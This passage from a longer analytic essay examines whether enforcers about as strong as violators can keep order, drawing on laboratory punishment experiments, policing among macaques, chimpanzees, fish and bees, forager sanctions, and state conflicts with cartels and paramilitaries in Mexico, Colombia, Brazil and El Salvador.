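In the experiment, the two effects seem to have cancelled out. For a given average effectiveness, unequal groups cooperated as much as equal ones and were just as efficient. Strong members contributed about as much as weak ones, but they punished more and earned more.

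These results offer some support for Hart's view that a group of cooperators can restrain a somewhat stronger member. The strong players did not exploit their position by contributing less. But their advantage was limited. Three weak members could still punish the strong one together, and the strong member could not retaliate because players did not learn who had punished them. The experiment shows that unequal power need not harm cooperation when punishers are anonymous, but few enforcers are.

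### One strong partner and one weak partner

Outside the laboratory, people seem to consider a violator's strength before confronting him. In a field study by Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2014), both men and women were more likely to confront a woman than a man for dropping litter. Survey respondents who would not confront anybody most often gave fear of retaliation as their reason.

Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, set up such confrontations in pairs. At University College London, 120 people each played two prisoner's dilemmas of 50 rounds, knowing only that each game would last between 20 and 100 rounds. In the notation of the fishing example, T was 3, R was 1, P was 0 and S was −2. After each round, either player could pay 1 unit to punish the other. Punishment by a weak player took 1 unit from the target,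 and punishment by a strong player took 4. Everyone played one game against someone of their own type and one against someone of the other type. Because each player had only one opponent, they knew who had punished them and could retaliate in the next round. Players could sit out any round.

| Player and partner | Rounds in which the player cooperated | How often a player who had cooperated punished a partner's defection |
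|---|---|---|
| Weak player, weak partner | 70% | 25% |
| Weak player, strong partner | 77% | 31% |
| Strong player, weak partner | 78% | 59% |
| Strong player, strong partner | 84% | 39% |

Both strong and weak players cooperated more when their partner was strong. Yet Bone and colleagues found no sign that being punished made a player more cooperative. Players responded instead to their partner's last move. A player who defected cooperated in the next round 48 per cent of the time if the partner had cooperated, but 10 per cent if the partner had also defected. Punishment by a partner who had cooperated did not make the defector any more likely to cooperate, and between two strong players it appeared to make cooperation less likely.

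| Player who defected, and the partner who had cooperated | Cooperated next if the partner did not punish | Cooperated next if the partner punished |
|---|---|---|
| Weak player, either type of partner | 43% | 35% |
| Strong player, weak partner | 59% | 61% |
| Strong player, strong partner | 71% | 22% |

Only the last of these differences is large. Pairs of strong players cooperated the most, but when one punished the other, cooperation usually did not resume in the next round. Mutual deterrence between armed states might have the same weakness.

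Bone and colleagues expected weak players to accept punishment from strong ones, because retaliating would expose them to more. But weak players retaliated in 21 per cent of the cases where a strong, cooperating partner had just punished them for defecting. Strong players did so in 24 per cent of such cases. Nobody retaliated against a weak partner, whereas the deterrence models predict more retaliation against weak partners because it is safer. Perhaps players did not think the loss of 1 from a weak partner's punishment was worth retaliating over. Bone and colleagues also suspected that people saw strong players' punishments as a way of getting ahead rather than of upholding a rule. They recorded only about a hundred opportunities to retaliate, so the percentages are uncertain.

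Weak players could also avoid punishment by sitting out a round. They did so in 19 per cent of rounds with strong partners, compared with 12 per cent with weak ones, and both weak and strong players were more likely to sit out after being punished. A citizen who moves away or hides his income does something similar, and the enforcer gets neither compliance nor cooperation from him.

### Threats and actual punishments

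Strong partners got more cooperation although their punishments did not work, possibly because the threat of punishment deterred people and its execution did not. Players who most feared punishment would then cooperate from the start and rarely receive any, so those who were punished would mostly be people who did not care much about it. Partners also chose which defections to punish, and if they punished the most stubborn defectors, punishment would look less effective than it was. The experimenters assigned the partner's strength at random, so the higher cooperation with strong partners is better evidence about cause and effect.

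The threat was not very severe either. A player gained 2 units by defecting against a cooperative partner. Strong players who had cooperated punished 59 per cent of defections by weak partners, so a weak player who defected lost about 2.4 units to punishment on average. Between strong players, the average loss was about 1.6 units, less than the gain from defecting. Since pairs of strong players still cooperated in 84 per cent of rounds, they must have had other reasons to cooperate, such as the prospect of losing the partner's future cooperation.

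In this first experiment players could only cooperate fully or not at all, so a player who had resumed cooperating because his partner cooperated could not increase his cooperation in response to punishment. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016) therefore ran a second experiment with 120 participants, reported in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*. Each player chose to cooperate for between zero and five seconds. Both earned one unit per second until one of them stopped, and whoever stopped first received a bonus of 6 units. A strong player's punishment now took 6 units from the target, enough to cancel the bonus.

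The results were much the same. The median cooperation level of weak players was 3.3 seconds with strong partners and 2.5 with weak ones. But players punished by a more cooperative partner were no more likely to increase their cooperation than those such a partner had not punished, whatever the strengths of the two. Both strong and weak players retaliated. Weak players punished strong partners in 14 per cent of cases and weak partners in 19 per cent, whereas in the first experiment they had punished strong partners more often.

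Bone and colleagues suggested several reasons why punishment failed. A cheater still earned more than his partner in that round even after a strong partner punished him, so a player who mainly wanted to out-earn his partner had no reason to stop. The instructions used the neutral labels "Type 1" and "Type 2", which may not have made players feel dominant or subordinate. Players also could not start with a mild punishment and escalate if the partner kept cheating. Police can usually do this, and the threat of escalation may be much of the reason a small fine works.

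### Enforcers whom people accept

People also respond to what they think an enforcer wants. Bone and colleagues describe an experiment by Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah (2014) in which a senior worker could propose how much a junior partner should invest and punish the junior for refusing. Juniors did not obey when they knew that the senior was exploiting them, but they were more likely to comply when they had incomplete information about the senior's earnings.

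This suggests that a strong enforcer who uses its power for private gain may lose obedience as well as trust. The commitment models predict that people who fear expropriation will produce less, but the juniors' behaviour suggests that they may also resent such gain regardless of their own profit. An unpleasant alternative is that the enforcer could hide what it takes.

People may accept a central enforcer more readily if they have chosen it. Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman tested this with Ugandan farmers in an experiment published in 2011, in which one person in a group could punish the others. The farmers cooperated more when they had elected this person than when the person was chosen at random. Bone and colleagues cite the advantage of elected over randomly chosen authorities as a sign that legitimacy matters for central enforcers as well as for people who punish each other.

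An election gives an enforcer no extra force, so the advantage of being elected must come from how people regard the enforcer or from what they expect of one another. Basu's theory would explain it as coordination, because after an election everyone expects the others to obey the winner. The farmers may also have thought that an elected person deserved obedience. The difference matters for enforcers who are about as strong as the people they govern, because expectations can shift quickly if a rival claims the office, while a sense of obligation might last longer.

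### Effectiveness, inequality and retaliation

The results of these experiments seem to conflict on whether punishment works, but the experiments varied three different things: how effective punishment is, the difference in what two players can do to each other, and whether the target can retaliate against the punisher. These can vary separately, so equals can sometimes punish each other very effectively, and a much stronger enforcer can still face retaliation.

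| Experiment | Players | Effectiveness | Unequal power | Retaliation possible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikiforakis and Normann | Groups of four | 1 to 4 | No | No | Contributions rose at 3 and 4 |
| Nikiforakis | Groups of four | Varied with the target's income | No | Yes, once per period | Contributions fell over time |
| Engelmann and Nikiforakis | Groups of four | 3 | No | Yes, without a fixed limit | Contributions held up, but earnings gained little |
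| Nikiforakis and colleagues | Groups of four | Varied between members | Yes | No | Same as equal groups |
| Bone and colleagues, 2015 | Pairs | 1 or 4 | In half the games | Yes | Punishment had no added benefit |
| Bone and colleagues, 2016 | Pairs | 1 or 6 | In half the games | Yes | Punishment had no added benefit |

Punishment succeeded most clearly in groups whose members could punish cheaply and without retaliation. Unequal power made little difference in those groups. Punishment with an effectiveness of 4 or 6 did not help in the pairs, where players could retaliate, so high effectiveness is not enough on its own.

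However, the pairs also differed from the groups in who suffers when a player stops cooperating. In a pair, a player can stop cooperating with a cheating partner without hurting anyone else. In a group of four, a member who stops contributing in protest also hurts the two who did nothing wrong. Punishment is useful in a group because it can be aimed at one person, but in a pair the threat to stop cooperating already targets the only other player. Punishment may therefore have failed in Bone and colleagues' experiments as much because of the number of players as because of retaliation.

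In the deterrence inequalities, effectiveness raises the sanction s that an enforcer can afford, retaliation raises the cost c of imposing it, and unequal power makes both depend on who is punishing whom. None of these experiments varied q, the enforcer's chance of prevailing, because every punishment succeeded once a player paid for it. The experiments can show that people hesitate to punish someone who will retaliate, but not how compliance changes as an enforcer becomes likely to lose.

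None of these experiments combined all the conditions in Hart's problem, in which several weaker cooperators face one stronger violator who can retaliate against each of them. Nikiforakis and colleagues placed a strong member in a group of weaker ones, but kept punishers anonymous, so the strong member could not tell whom to retaliate against. Bone and colleagues let strong players retaliate, but gave their weak partners no allies. An experiment could easily combine the two designs by telling the strong member of a group who had punished him. It would test whether the weaker members still punish him when each would prefer that someone else do it first.

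### What small games cannot show

The stakes in these experiments were very low. In the first experiment by Bone and colleagues, a unit was worth 6 pence, so the heaviest punishment cost its target 24 pence; in the second, it cost 12 pence. Someone who ignores such a loss, or retaliates out of pride, might behave quite differently if he could lose his home or his life. Higher stakes could make the weak more submissive, but they could also make potential punishers more timid, and these results don't show which effect would be larger.

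Most participants were students, who had no experience of enforcing rules against one another and went home after an hour or two, whereas real enforcers train, follow orders and answer to colleagues. The Ugandan farmers are an important exception. Laboratory groups also consist of individuals, while many strong violators are organisations that can replace a punished leader or keep fighting when some members would prefer to stop.

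The rules of the games also prevented decisive defeat. In Engelmann and Nikiforakis's experiment, a player whose earnings for a period fell to zero or below could not punish anyone for the rest of that period, but could take revenge in the next. In a 2015 experiment by Bone and colleagues, a game ended if either player went bankrupt, which happened only three times. Players could not disarm an opponent permanently, as the gunslingers in Fearon's example can, or spend their earnings on becoming stronger. The experiments are therefore a better model of disputes that both sides survive than of coups or conquests.

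Finally, a player in these games could destroy another's earnings but could not take them. Without a state, people may also fight to rob each other, and weapons can be used for protection or theft. Powell and Wilson (2008) and Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2012) studied this problem in laboratory experiments on predation and protection. Their experiments are closer to Hirshleifer's anarchy than the public-goods game is, because a player can profit from harming someone. A punisher who profits from punishing needs no public spirit to do it, but he also has a reason to punish people who have done nothing wrong.

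## Observation of policing in animal and forager societies

Players in the punishment experiments could not lose a fight with the person they punished, but a monkey that intervenes in a fight may get bitten. Biologists who study primates call it "policing" when a third party intervenes without taking sides. This behavior is puzzling because the intervener takes the risk while the whole group benefits from the peace. Records of which animals police and what happens to them show how strong an enforcer has to be when its targets can hurt it.

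### Power among pigtailed macaques

Flack, de Waal and Krakauer (2005), in *Social Structure, Robustness, and Policing Cost in a Cognitively Sophisticated Species*, studied 84 pigtailed macaques, 48 of them socially mature, in a compound at a primate research centre in Georgia. They measured power with a signal called the silent bared-teeth display, in which a monkey draws back its lips. In any pair, the same monkey almost always gives the display, and that monkey usually yields in a conflict. Flack and de Waal (2007) distinguish displays that signal immediate submission from those that acknowledge a lasting subordinate position. The power index counted only the 1,218 displays given in peaceful situations.

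An animal's power is the number of displays it receives, T, multiplied by a measure of how evenly they come from different senders:

power = T × H, where H = −Σ r log r

Here r is each sender's share of the displays a monkey receives. With natural logarithms, a monkey that receives 40 displays from a single sender scores 0, and one that receives four from each of ten senders scores 92. The index therefore measures how widely the group agrees that an animal would win. Krakauer, Page and Flack (2011), in *The Immuno-Dynamics of Conflict Intervention in Social Systems*, compare the displays to votes, because the monkeys use them to decide who will be able to police. As in the coordination models, an enforcer's strength depends partly on what others expect.

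Power was very unequal, with scores ranging from 0 to about 1,100 and a mean of 81. According to Krakauer and colleagues, the three males who specialised in policing had about 24, 9 and 8 times the average power of the other mature animals.

In 156 hours of observation, the mature monkeys made 447 policing interventions. They walked up to a fight, stood between the opponents, or threatened both at once. In 189 cases the fight stopped or became milder within five seconds. The same three males and the top-ranking female together accounted for 73 per cent of these successes, an average of 34.5 each. Nearly all their interventions were in fights between animals unrelated to them.

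Flack and colleagues explain this by the cost of intervening, which is very low for an animal that no one will fight. The most powerful male policed more than 100 times without meeting any aggression. In the deterrence model, his chance of prevailing (q) was high and his cost of acting (c) was close to zero, so even a small benefit from a quieter group made policing worthwhile. Weaker animals that policed succeeded less often and met more aggression. Power accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in how often animals policed, and the number of relatives in the group accounted for very little.

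The data are less informative about modest advantages in strength. Among the 33 animals with below-average power, differences in power did not predict the cost of policing. The two were very closely related among the 12 animals with above-average power, but that result depended heavily on the top male.

Flack and colleagues also built a model in which an intervener succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−r × gap), where the gap is its lead in power over the stronger of the two fighters and r is now a constant. If r is 1, a gap of 0.1 gives a 10 per cent chance of success and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. They found that fighting harms a group most when power is moderately unequal, because the stronger animals can then do serious damage but the differences are too small to prevent fights. The formula gives an intervener no chance against an equal, whereas Tullock's gives it an even one. The model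 therefore assumes that policing requires superiority, so it cannot count as evidence for that claim.

### Taking the police away

In an experiment on the same group, Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005, *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies*) tested whether these animals kept the peace or just happened to live in a peaceful group. The researchers confined the three males indoors for ten hours at a time, on randomly chosen days about two weeks apart. They left the top female in place because removing her might have upset the ranking among females.

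Fights were only slightly more frequent without the males, at 7.3 an hour compared with 7.1 when they were present, calculated from the reported totals. But the monkeys bit more and joined one another's attacks about twice as often. The average share of an animal's fights that ended in friendly contact between opponents or interveners fell from 25 to 17 per cent. The monkeys also groomed and played less, and no other monkey took over the policing.

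The absence of the males also changed the other monkeys' social ties. *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates* (Flack, Girvan and colleagues, 2006) compared days without the three males with ordinary days, and left the males out of the ordinary-day data so that the loss of their own friendships would not count as a change. The remaining animals had fewer grooming and play partners when the males were absent, and spent more of their time near friends of friends. The policers had intervened effectively in fewer than a fifth of fights, so their presence seems to have affected far more behaviour than they dealt with directly.

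Confining the three males could have disturbed the group for reasons other than the loss of policing. A struggle over their vacant ranks seems unlikely, because low-ranking animals started fewer fights with their superiors while the males were away. The permanent removal of a sick, low-ranking female had no comparable effect, although one weak female is a poor control for three large males. The greater limitation is that the results come from a single captive group, which one person observed in 1998. Later papers, including Daniels, Krakauer and Flack (2017), *Control of finite critical behaviour in a small-scale social system*, analyse the same animals, so they are not replications.

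### Rhesus macaques and chimpanzees

If policing requires such unequal power, it should be rare. In *Detecting Instability in Animal Social Networks*, Beisner, Jackson and colleagues (2011) suspected that most animal societies lack the necessary inequality, and proposed kinship as another source of stability. In the captive rhesus macaques they studied, families whose members were less closely related fought among themselves more and suffered more wounds.

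Rhesus macaques police fights, but they usually take sides. Beisner and McCowan (2013), in *Policing in Nonhuman Primates*, recorded 5,485 interventions in seven captive groups, and only 440 were impartial. Groups with more successful impartial interventions in fights among three or more animals had fewer wounds. Aggression was less severe in groups where interveners more often succeeded in helping unrelated animals in such fights, and more severe where they more often helped relatives in fights between two animals. Impartiality may therefore matter less than whether the intervener is helping a relative.

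Rank still mattered, since a monkey that helped an unrelated subordinate clearly outranked the animal it opposed in about four-fifths of cases. Targets fought back in 0.7 per cent of impartial interventions and about 8 per cent of interventions for unrelated subordinates, but in 45.5 per cent of interventions for subordinate relatives in two-way fights.

The comparison between groups is weak because it covers only seven groups, and an already calm group may be easier to police. The size of the estimated effect is also unreliable. All else being equal, the statistical model predicts 45 times as many wounds per animal in the group with the fewest successful impartial interventions as in the group with the most, but the actual wounding rates differed only about sevenfold.

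The main chimpanzee study is Rudolf von Rohr, Koski and colleagues (2012), *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees*. At a Swiss zoo in Gossau, keepers had just introduced three females, and a younger male was displacing the top male. These two males policed 69 of the 438 conflicts and stopped 60 of those, facing aggression only once. All eight of their joint interventions worked. Two of the new females soon ranked just below them but did not police, perhaps because the group had not accepted them yet.

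Policing was much rarer in two larger zoo groups, where high-ranking females did some of it.

| Group | Period | Conflicts | Share policed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossau | Unstable | 438 | 15.75% |
| Basel | Unstable | 66 | 6% |
| Arnhem | Unstable | 376 | 2.7% |
| Arnhem | Stable | 365 | 0.8% |
| Chester | Unstable | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| Chester | Stable | 256 | 0% |

Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees police to stabilise the group, since they do it most when relationships are unsettled. The evidence is thin. At Arnhem, the difference is about ten interventions versus three. At Chester, even the unstable period's rate would have produced less than one intervention in 256 conflicts. Gossau is still interesting because its two policers were close rivals who could not securely dominate each other, yet both had enough authority to police everyone else.

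### Cleaner fish, bees and wasps

Punishers can also benefit directly from punishing. Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off larger "client" fish, but they prefer the client's mucus. When a male and female clean together and the female eats mucus, the client tends to swim away and the male loses his meal. Raihani, Grutter and Bshary (2010), in *Punishers Benefit from Third-Party Punishment in Fish*, imitated this with plates of food that they removed as soon as a fish ate the preferred item. Males chased females who ate it, and the females then ate less of it. The male is larger and the female does not retaliate, so he risks little and gets more to eat. Like Hume's powerless creatures, though, the female has no similar means of disciplining him.

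Honeybees are the main example of policing by enforcers that are no stronger than offenders. Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Ratnieks and Visscher (1989), in *Worker Policing in the Honeybee*, placed eggs from workers and from queens in hives and found that workers removed the workers' eggs much faster than the queens'. The police were ordinary workers, like those that had laid the eggs they removed faster.

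Their motive comes from an unusual pattern of kinship. On the standard scale, a worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to the queen's son. If the queen has mated with n males who fathered equal shares of the workers, her average relatedness to another worker's son is

0.125 + 0.25/n

If the queen has mated with ten males, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.15. Each worker would do best genetically by raising her own sons, but she does better with the queen's sons than with those of other workers. As Flack and colleagues note, she therefore benefits from eating the other workers' eggs. This incentive disappears if the queen has mated with only two males, and reverses if she has mated with one.

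Enforcement takes little effort because an egg cannot fight back and any worker can eat it. Having many workers also makes up for poor detection. If each passing worker had a 10 per cent chance of recognising and eating an illegitimate egg, 4 per cent of such eggs would survive 30 passers-by. Destroying the egg takes away what the offender gained by laying it, so workers do not have to catch or hurt her.

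Policing in insect societies destroys workers' eggs and also appears to deter workers from laying them. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced Altruism in Insect Societies*, compared ten species of wasps and bees. Where policing destroyed workers' eggs more effectively, a smaller share of workers tried to lay any. The workers don't need to understand the risk, since natural selection can favour those that don't waste effort on eggs likely to be destroyed.

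### Weapons and coalitions among foragers

Human beings can make up for physical weakness with weapons. James Woodburn's *Egalitarian Societies* (1982) describes foragers such as the Hadza of Tanzania, among whom every man had hunting weapons that could kill people. A man with a grievance could shoot someone from ambush or while the victim slept, and nobody could guard against this all the time. Woodburn saw this vulnerability as a check on anyone who tried to dominate the others, whereas Hobbes thought it would drive people to war.

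Ambush makes relative strength matter less (a low m in Tullock's formula), which weakens a bully but also endangers anyone who tries to punish him alone.

In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, Christopher Boehm (1993) drew on ethnographies of several dozen small societies to argue that ordinary members restrain would-be leaders by acting together. They usually begin with criticism and ridicule, and may go on to disobey, ostracise or abandon an overbearing man. In extreme cases they kill him. The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded such a killing among the !Kung of the Kalahari, who shot a repeated murderer with poisoned arrows and then stabbed his body with spears. When many people take part, the dead man's relatives have no single killer to blame. Boehm noted that a group may also ask one of the man's close relatives to kill him, which avoids starting a feud. Both methods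 reduce the risk of retaliation, which discouraged punishers in laboratory experiments.

Critics have questioned how much these sanctions explain. Woodburn himself emphasised that Hadza could easily move to another camp and find food without anybody's permission, so a would-be ruler had little to withhold from them. Access to lethal weapons does not by itself keep people equal, since some foragers who had it and stored large amounts of food, such as peoples of the Northwest Coast of North America, also had nobles and slaves.

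Researchers also disagree about how often foragers punish. Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues write that most small-scale foragers do not use direct or collectively funded punishment. The philosopher Francesco Guala (2012) argued in *Reciprocity* that ethnographies contain little of the costly individual punishment seen in experiments, and much more gossip, mockery and avoidance. This fits Boehm's milder sanctions quite well, but makes it doubtful that everyday order depends on executions. Executions are rare, and ethnographers usually learned of them from stories told years later. The equality ethnographers described was also often mainly among adult men, who owned most of the weapons.

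### Cheap punishment without a stronger enforcer

Policing plausibly needs highly unequal power, as Flack and colleagues suggest, when animals must intervene in fights, but enforcement in general does not. Honeybees can police others of equal strength because they attack eggs, which are defenceless. Foragers can do so because many people can share the risk or use sanctions that take little effort, such as laughter. An enforcer about as strong as the violator might therefore target something that the violator values and cannot protect. Such targets do not always stay vulnerable. Bundy's cattle could not resist the federal agents, but he had armed supporters to defend them.

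Zoo and laboratory animals are an imperfect guide even to their own species. They cannot leave, whereas a wild group might split up when fighting gets worse. Keepers also feed them, treat their wounds and sometimes remove troublemakers, as happened in all seven rhesus groups.

Policing among animals is even less like law. A macaque that breaks up a fight does not announce a rule, decide who broke it or submit to it himself. Bees police partly because of how they are related, a motive that a government cannot give its inspectors. None of these animals had to enforce a promise about the future, which is the harder problem for states that sign treaties or make peace with rebels.

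## Histories of states facing armed rivals and of agreements without a superior enforcer

The Mexican army is far larger than any drug cartel, but in October 2019 it lost a battle in Culiacán, the capital of Sinaloa. Soldiers and members of the National Guard had detained Ovidio Guzmán, a son of the imprisoned trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán. According to the defence secretary's account in OCCRP's *Mexico* (2019), cartel gunmen with armoured vehicles, .50-calibre machine guns and rocket launchers surrounded them and cut them off from reinforcement. The soldiers handed Guzmán back. DW's *Shootout rages in El Chapo's cartel stronghold* (2019) reports that President Andrés Manuel López Obrador defended the release, saying that capturing a criminal was not worth more than people's lives.

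The government tried again to arrest Guzmán in January 2023, after six months of intelligence work, according to DW's *29 killed in Mexico's operation to arrest son of El Chapo* (2023). The cartel used much the same method, setting up at least 19 blockades and attacking the international airport and a military airbase, as Small Wars Journal recounts. When gunmen opened fire with half a dozen .50-calibre machine guns, the army called in helicopter gunships, the Associated Press reported. This time the army flew Guzmán to Mexico City, and later that year Mexico extradited him to the United States.

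| | October 2019 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal forces | About 350 | 3,586 |
| Deaths on the government side | 2 | 10 |
| Deaths among gunmen | 8 | 19 |
| Civilian deaths | 4 | None reported |
| Result | Guzmán released | Guzmán jailed |

The figures for 2019 are rough and come from an online encyclopedia article, *Battle of Culiacán*, which puts the cartel's strength that day at 700 to 800 gunmen. InSight Crime reported that the government at first described its own force as a routine patrol of 30 men. The number of troops in 2023 is the government's, as reported in *Mexico says 3,586 soldiers involved in operation to capture El Chapo's son* (Norman-Diamond, 2023). Woodhouse (2023) reports that another 35 soldiers were wounded in that operation.

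If 750 gunmen had fought on both days, Tullock's formula with m set to 1 would give the state a 32 per cent chance of prevailing in 2019 and an 83 per cent chance in 2023. The number of gunmen in 2023 is a guess, and the calculation counts people but not helicopters. But the outcome clearly depended on the ratio of forces in Culiacán that day, which the government could raise about tenfold by preparing. It could not do this for every arrest. Ten soldiers died to capture one man, and a government may accept such losses for a famous fugitive whom the United States wants but not for each of the people who work for him.

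In Culiacán, the force was small and the gunmen had the advantage before the release, so weakness on the spot caused the failure, though better planning would have avoided it. López Obrador's explanation also suggests that the fear of further deaths mattered as much as the chance of losing. Culiacán is a poor guide to how often this happens, because it became famous for going wrong in public, while arrests that police never attempt because they expect a battle usually go unreported. Falko Ernst of the International Crisis Group pointed out that gunmen killed thirteen police officers in an ambush in Michoacán the same week.

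### Bribes backed by threats

Traffickers rarely need to defeat an army, because an army and a court system consist of people whom they can approach one at a time. Colombian judges and officials who worked on drug cases often received a message in their first week asking "Plata o plomo?", meaning silver or lead. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, modelled this choice. A group offers an official a bribe for a favour and threatens to punish him if he refuses. He accepts if

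bribe + threatened punishment ≥ cost of the corrupt act

where the cost includes his conscience and the risk of being caught.

Suppose that this cost is 10. A group that can only bribe has to pay 10, but if it can also threaten a loss of 8, a bribe of 2 is enough. The threat adds little to the group's expenses because the group has to carry it out only against officials who refuse. Suppose also that one official in five is incorruptible, and that delivering a bribe or punishment of size x costs the group x²/2. With bribes alone, a favour has to be worth at least 50 to the group for it to gain from corruption. With the best mixture, a bribe of 2 and a threat of 8, the favour has to be worth only 10, so many more groups will find it worthwhile to corrupt somebody.

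An official with a salary of 50 ends up with 42 whether he refuses the bribe or accepts it (50 + 2 − 10). Anyone who could earn more than 42 elsewhere will stay out of public office. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that when violence is easier to use, there is more corruption and officials are less able. They also conclude that raising salaries may be an expensive remedy compared with reducing the opportunities for influence. In their model, immunity from prosecution protects honest officials from powerful groups that could threaten them with false charges where courts are weak. Immunity would be hard to explain if groups used only bribes.

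An example from Dal Bó and colleagues shows how a threat can influence many officials with few killings. In June 2002 the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a guerrilla army, demanded that 463 of 1,098 mayors resign. Two months later it had killed two mayors, and 222 had resigned. Dal Bó and colleagues also cite the International Commission of Jurists, which counted 1,600 of Colombia's 4,500 judges as having received death threats. When judicial employees went on strike in 1989, they asked for bulletproof vests and armoured cars instead of better pay.

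These episodes illustrate the model but do not test it, because Dal Bó and colleagues chose them for their prominent threats. They also assume that officials believe every threat. Causation could also run both ways, since a state that cannot protect its judges invites threats, and judges who give in to threats leave the state less able to protect anyone. The resignations still show why comparing armies can mislead, since the FARC was much weaker than the Colombian state but much stronger than an individual mayor.

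### Votes from Colombia's paramilitaries

A government may also leave an armed group alone because it gains from doing so. Colombia's paramilitaries, who had often formed to fight the guerrillas, combined in 1997 as the United Self-Defense Organization of Colombia (AUC). In 2001 its leaders and some politicians signed a secret document calling for the "refounding of the country". Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos (2013) argue in *The Monopoly of Violence* that politicians who share a paramilitary group's preferences have less reason to eliminate it if it can deliver votes.

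Paramilitaries in Colombia used terror and fraud to deliver votes. In the municipality of San Onofre, according to a peasant quoted in the press, a commander known as Cadena put the councillors' names in a bag, drew two, and threatened to kill them and some randomly chosen residents if his candidate lost. Elsewhere paramilitaries collected people's identity cards and voted in their place. By May 2009 the Colombian authorities, chiefly the supreme court, were investigating 39 members of the legislature for links with paramilitaries. Another 36 were under arrest, and courts had convicted 11. Together these groups made up almost a third of all legislators.

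Acemoglu and colleagues measured paramilitary presence by attacks per 1,000 inhabitants from 1997 to 2001, and counted the top quarter of municipalities as having a high presence. They compared votes for "third parties", the new parties outside the Liberal, Conservative and left-wing blocs. Many of these new parties had links with the AUC.

| Municipalities | Third parties' average Senate vote before 2001 | From 2002 |
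|---|---|---|
| High paramilitary presence | 21.4% | 52.7% |
| Low paramilitary presence | 26.0% | 45.0% |

Third parties gained everywhere, but about 12 percentage points more where paramilitaries were active. After controlling for other characteristics of the municipalities, the estimated difference is about 12 points in 2002 and 8 in 2006. No comparable pattern appeared for the guerrillas.

The more important result for enforcement concerns the 319 municipalities that already had paramilitaries. Where Álvaro Uribe won a larger share of the vote in the 2002 presidential election, paramilitary attacks were more frequent over the next three years. A vote share 10 percentage points higher was associated with 0.014 more attacks per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 0.21 in places with paramilitaries. The association was stronger where the previous conservative candidate had done badly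 and Uribe would therefore have needed more help. Acemoglu and colleagues did not find this second pattern when they repeated the test on years before the AUC entered politics.

Acemoglu and colleagues are rightly careful about cause and effect, because the main relation is only marginally significant and voters in some places may have come to like the paramilitaries' candidates. Attacks are also an awkward measure, since a group that fully controls a town has little need to attack anyone there. The researchers do not claim that Uribe had a formal pact with the AUC, and he extradited 14 of its leaders to the United States. If their account is right, though, weak enforcement in these places was partly a political choice, and having more soldiers would not have helped, because the government had little reason to send them there.

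### Crackdowns that depend on what traffickers do

Most drug traffickers in the world prefer to hide from the state, and those who fight it do not want to replace it. In *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars* (2014), the political scientist Benjamin Lessing argues that traffickers fight mainly to lower the price of bribes. A crackdown lets police officers demand larger bribes for looking away, and a trafficker who frightens them can pay less. He will use violence if the savings on bribes outweigh the extra repression it provokes.

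Suppose that violence would save a trafficker 5 in bribes, and that the state inflicts losses of 10 on traffickers who hide and 12 on those who fight. Fighting adds only 2 to his losses, so he fights. If the state doubles its efforts against everybody, the losses become 20 and 24. Fighting now adds 4, so he still fights, and the saving has probably grown because bribes have risen. If the state instead reduces the loss for hiding to 6 and keeps the loss for fighting at 12, fighting adds 6, which is more than the 5 he saves, so he is better off hiding.

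Lessing calls this difference the conditionality of repression. He concludes that enough of it can always induce cartels to hide, whatever the state's overall capacity for repression. Weak enforcers could then save their strength for the worst offenders. His conclusion probably needs a qualification, because in the example a state that could never inflict a loss greater than 4 would fail even if it left quiet traffickers completely alone.

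Lessing mainly compares Mexico with Rio de Janeiro. President Felipe Calderón sent the army against all of Mexico's cartels "without distinction" soon after taking office in 2006, and violence between cartels and the state rose ninefold over the next six years. In Rio, police killed 1,330 civilians in 2007, and the authorities introduced a policy called Pacification the following year. Pacification involved a great deal of force, but Lessing argues that the force fell much more heavily on traffickers who fought back. By 2012 violence between traffickers and the state had fallen by 68 per cent.

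Lessing selected places where conflict between traffickers and the state was unusually severe, so his cases are weak evidence about the many places where traffickers never start fighting. He defends comparing a city with a country on the grounds that Rio's gangs resembled cartels elsewhere in organisation and firepower, and that state governors control most policing in Brazil. Cause and effect are harder to separate in Mexico because Calderón launched his crackdown in response to rising violence. Fights among cartels, which account for about 88 per cent of drug-related homicides there, may also have spilled over into attacks on the state.

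Rio's improvement did not last. The programme decayed, and in 2019 police in the state of Rio de Janeiro killed 1,814 people by official count, well above the 2007 figure. The conditional policy had largely lapsed by then, so this does not refute Lessing, but it shows how difficult such a policy is to keep up. In *The Challenge of Implementing Conditionality*, Lessing (2017) finds that reformers within the security forces made repression more conditional in Colombia and Rio but failed to do so in Mexico. Lessing thinks that Mexico's single-party governments had found it easier to make repression conditional, and that democratisation divided authority among officials who could not coordinate. A promise to go easier on quiet traffickers is also hard to defend in public. Calderón promised the opposite, and Lessing, quoted by InSight Crime, was not surprised that bribe negotiations then became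 so violent.

The state also has to know who started the violence. Traffickers in Mexico sometimes commit crimes in a rival's territory to draw the police there, a tactic known as heating up the plaza. A government that punishes every cartel, or the nearest one, whenever killings increase rewards this tactic. A state that uses conditional repression therefore has less need for overwhelming force, but it must identify who is responsible more accurately.

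### El Salvador since 2022

El Salvador's government took the opposite course, and its gangs hardly fought back. In 2015 the country had more than 100 homicides per 100,000 people, one of the highest rates in the world. By 2021, under President Nayib Bukele, the rate had dropped to about 18. In December of that year the US Treasury accused two of his officials of negotiating a secret truce with the gangs, which Bukele denied. Then, over one weekend in March 2022, gangs killed 87 people. The legislature declared a state of exception that suspended several rights, including the right to a lawyer on arrest, and allowed the police to hold people for 15 days without charge. The legislature was still renewing the measure every month in 2025.

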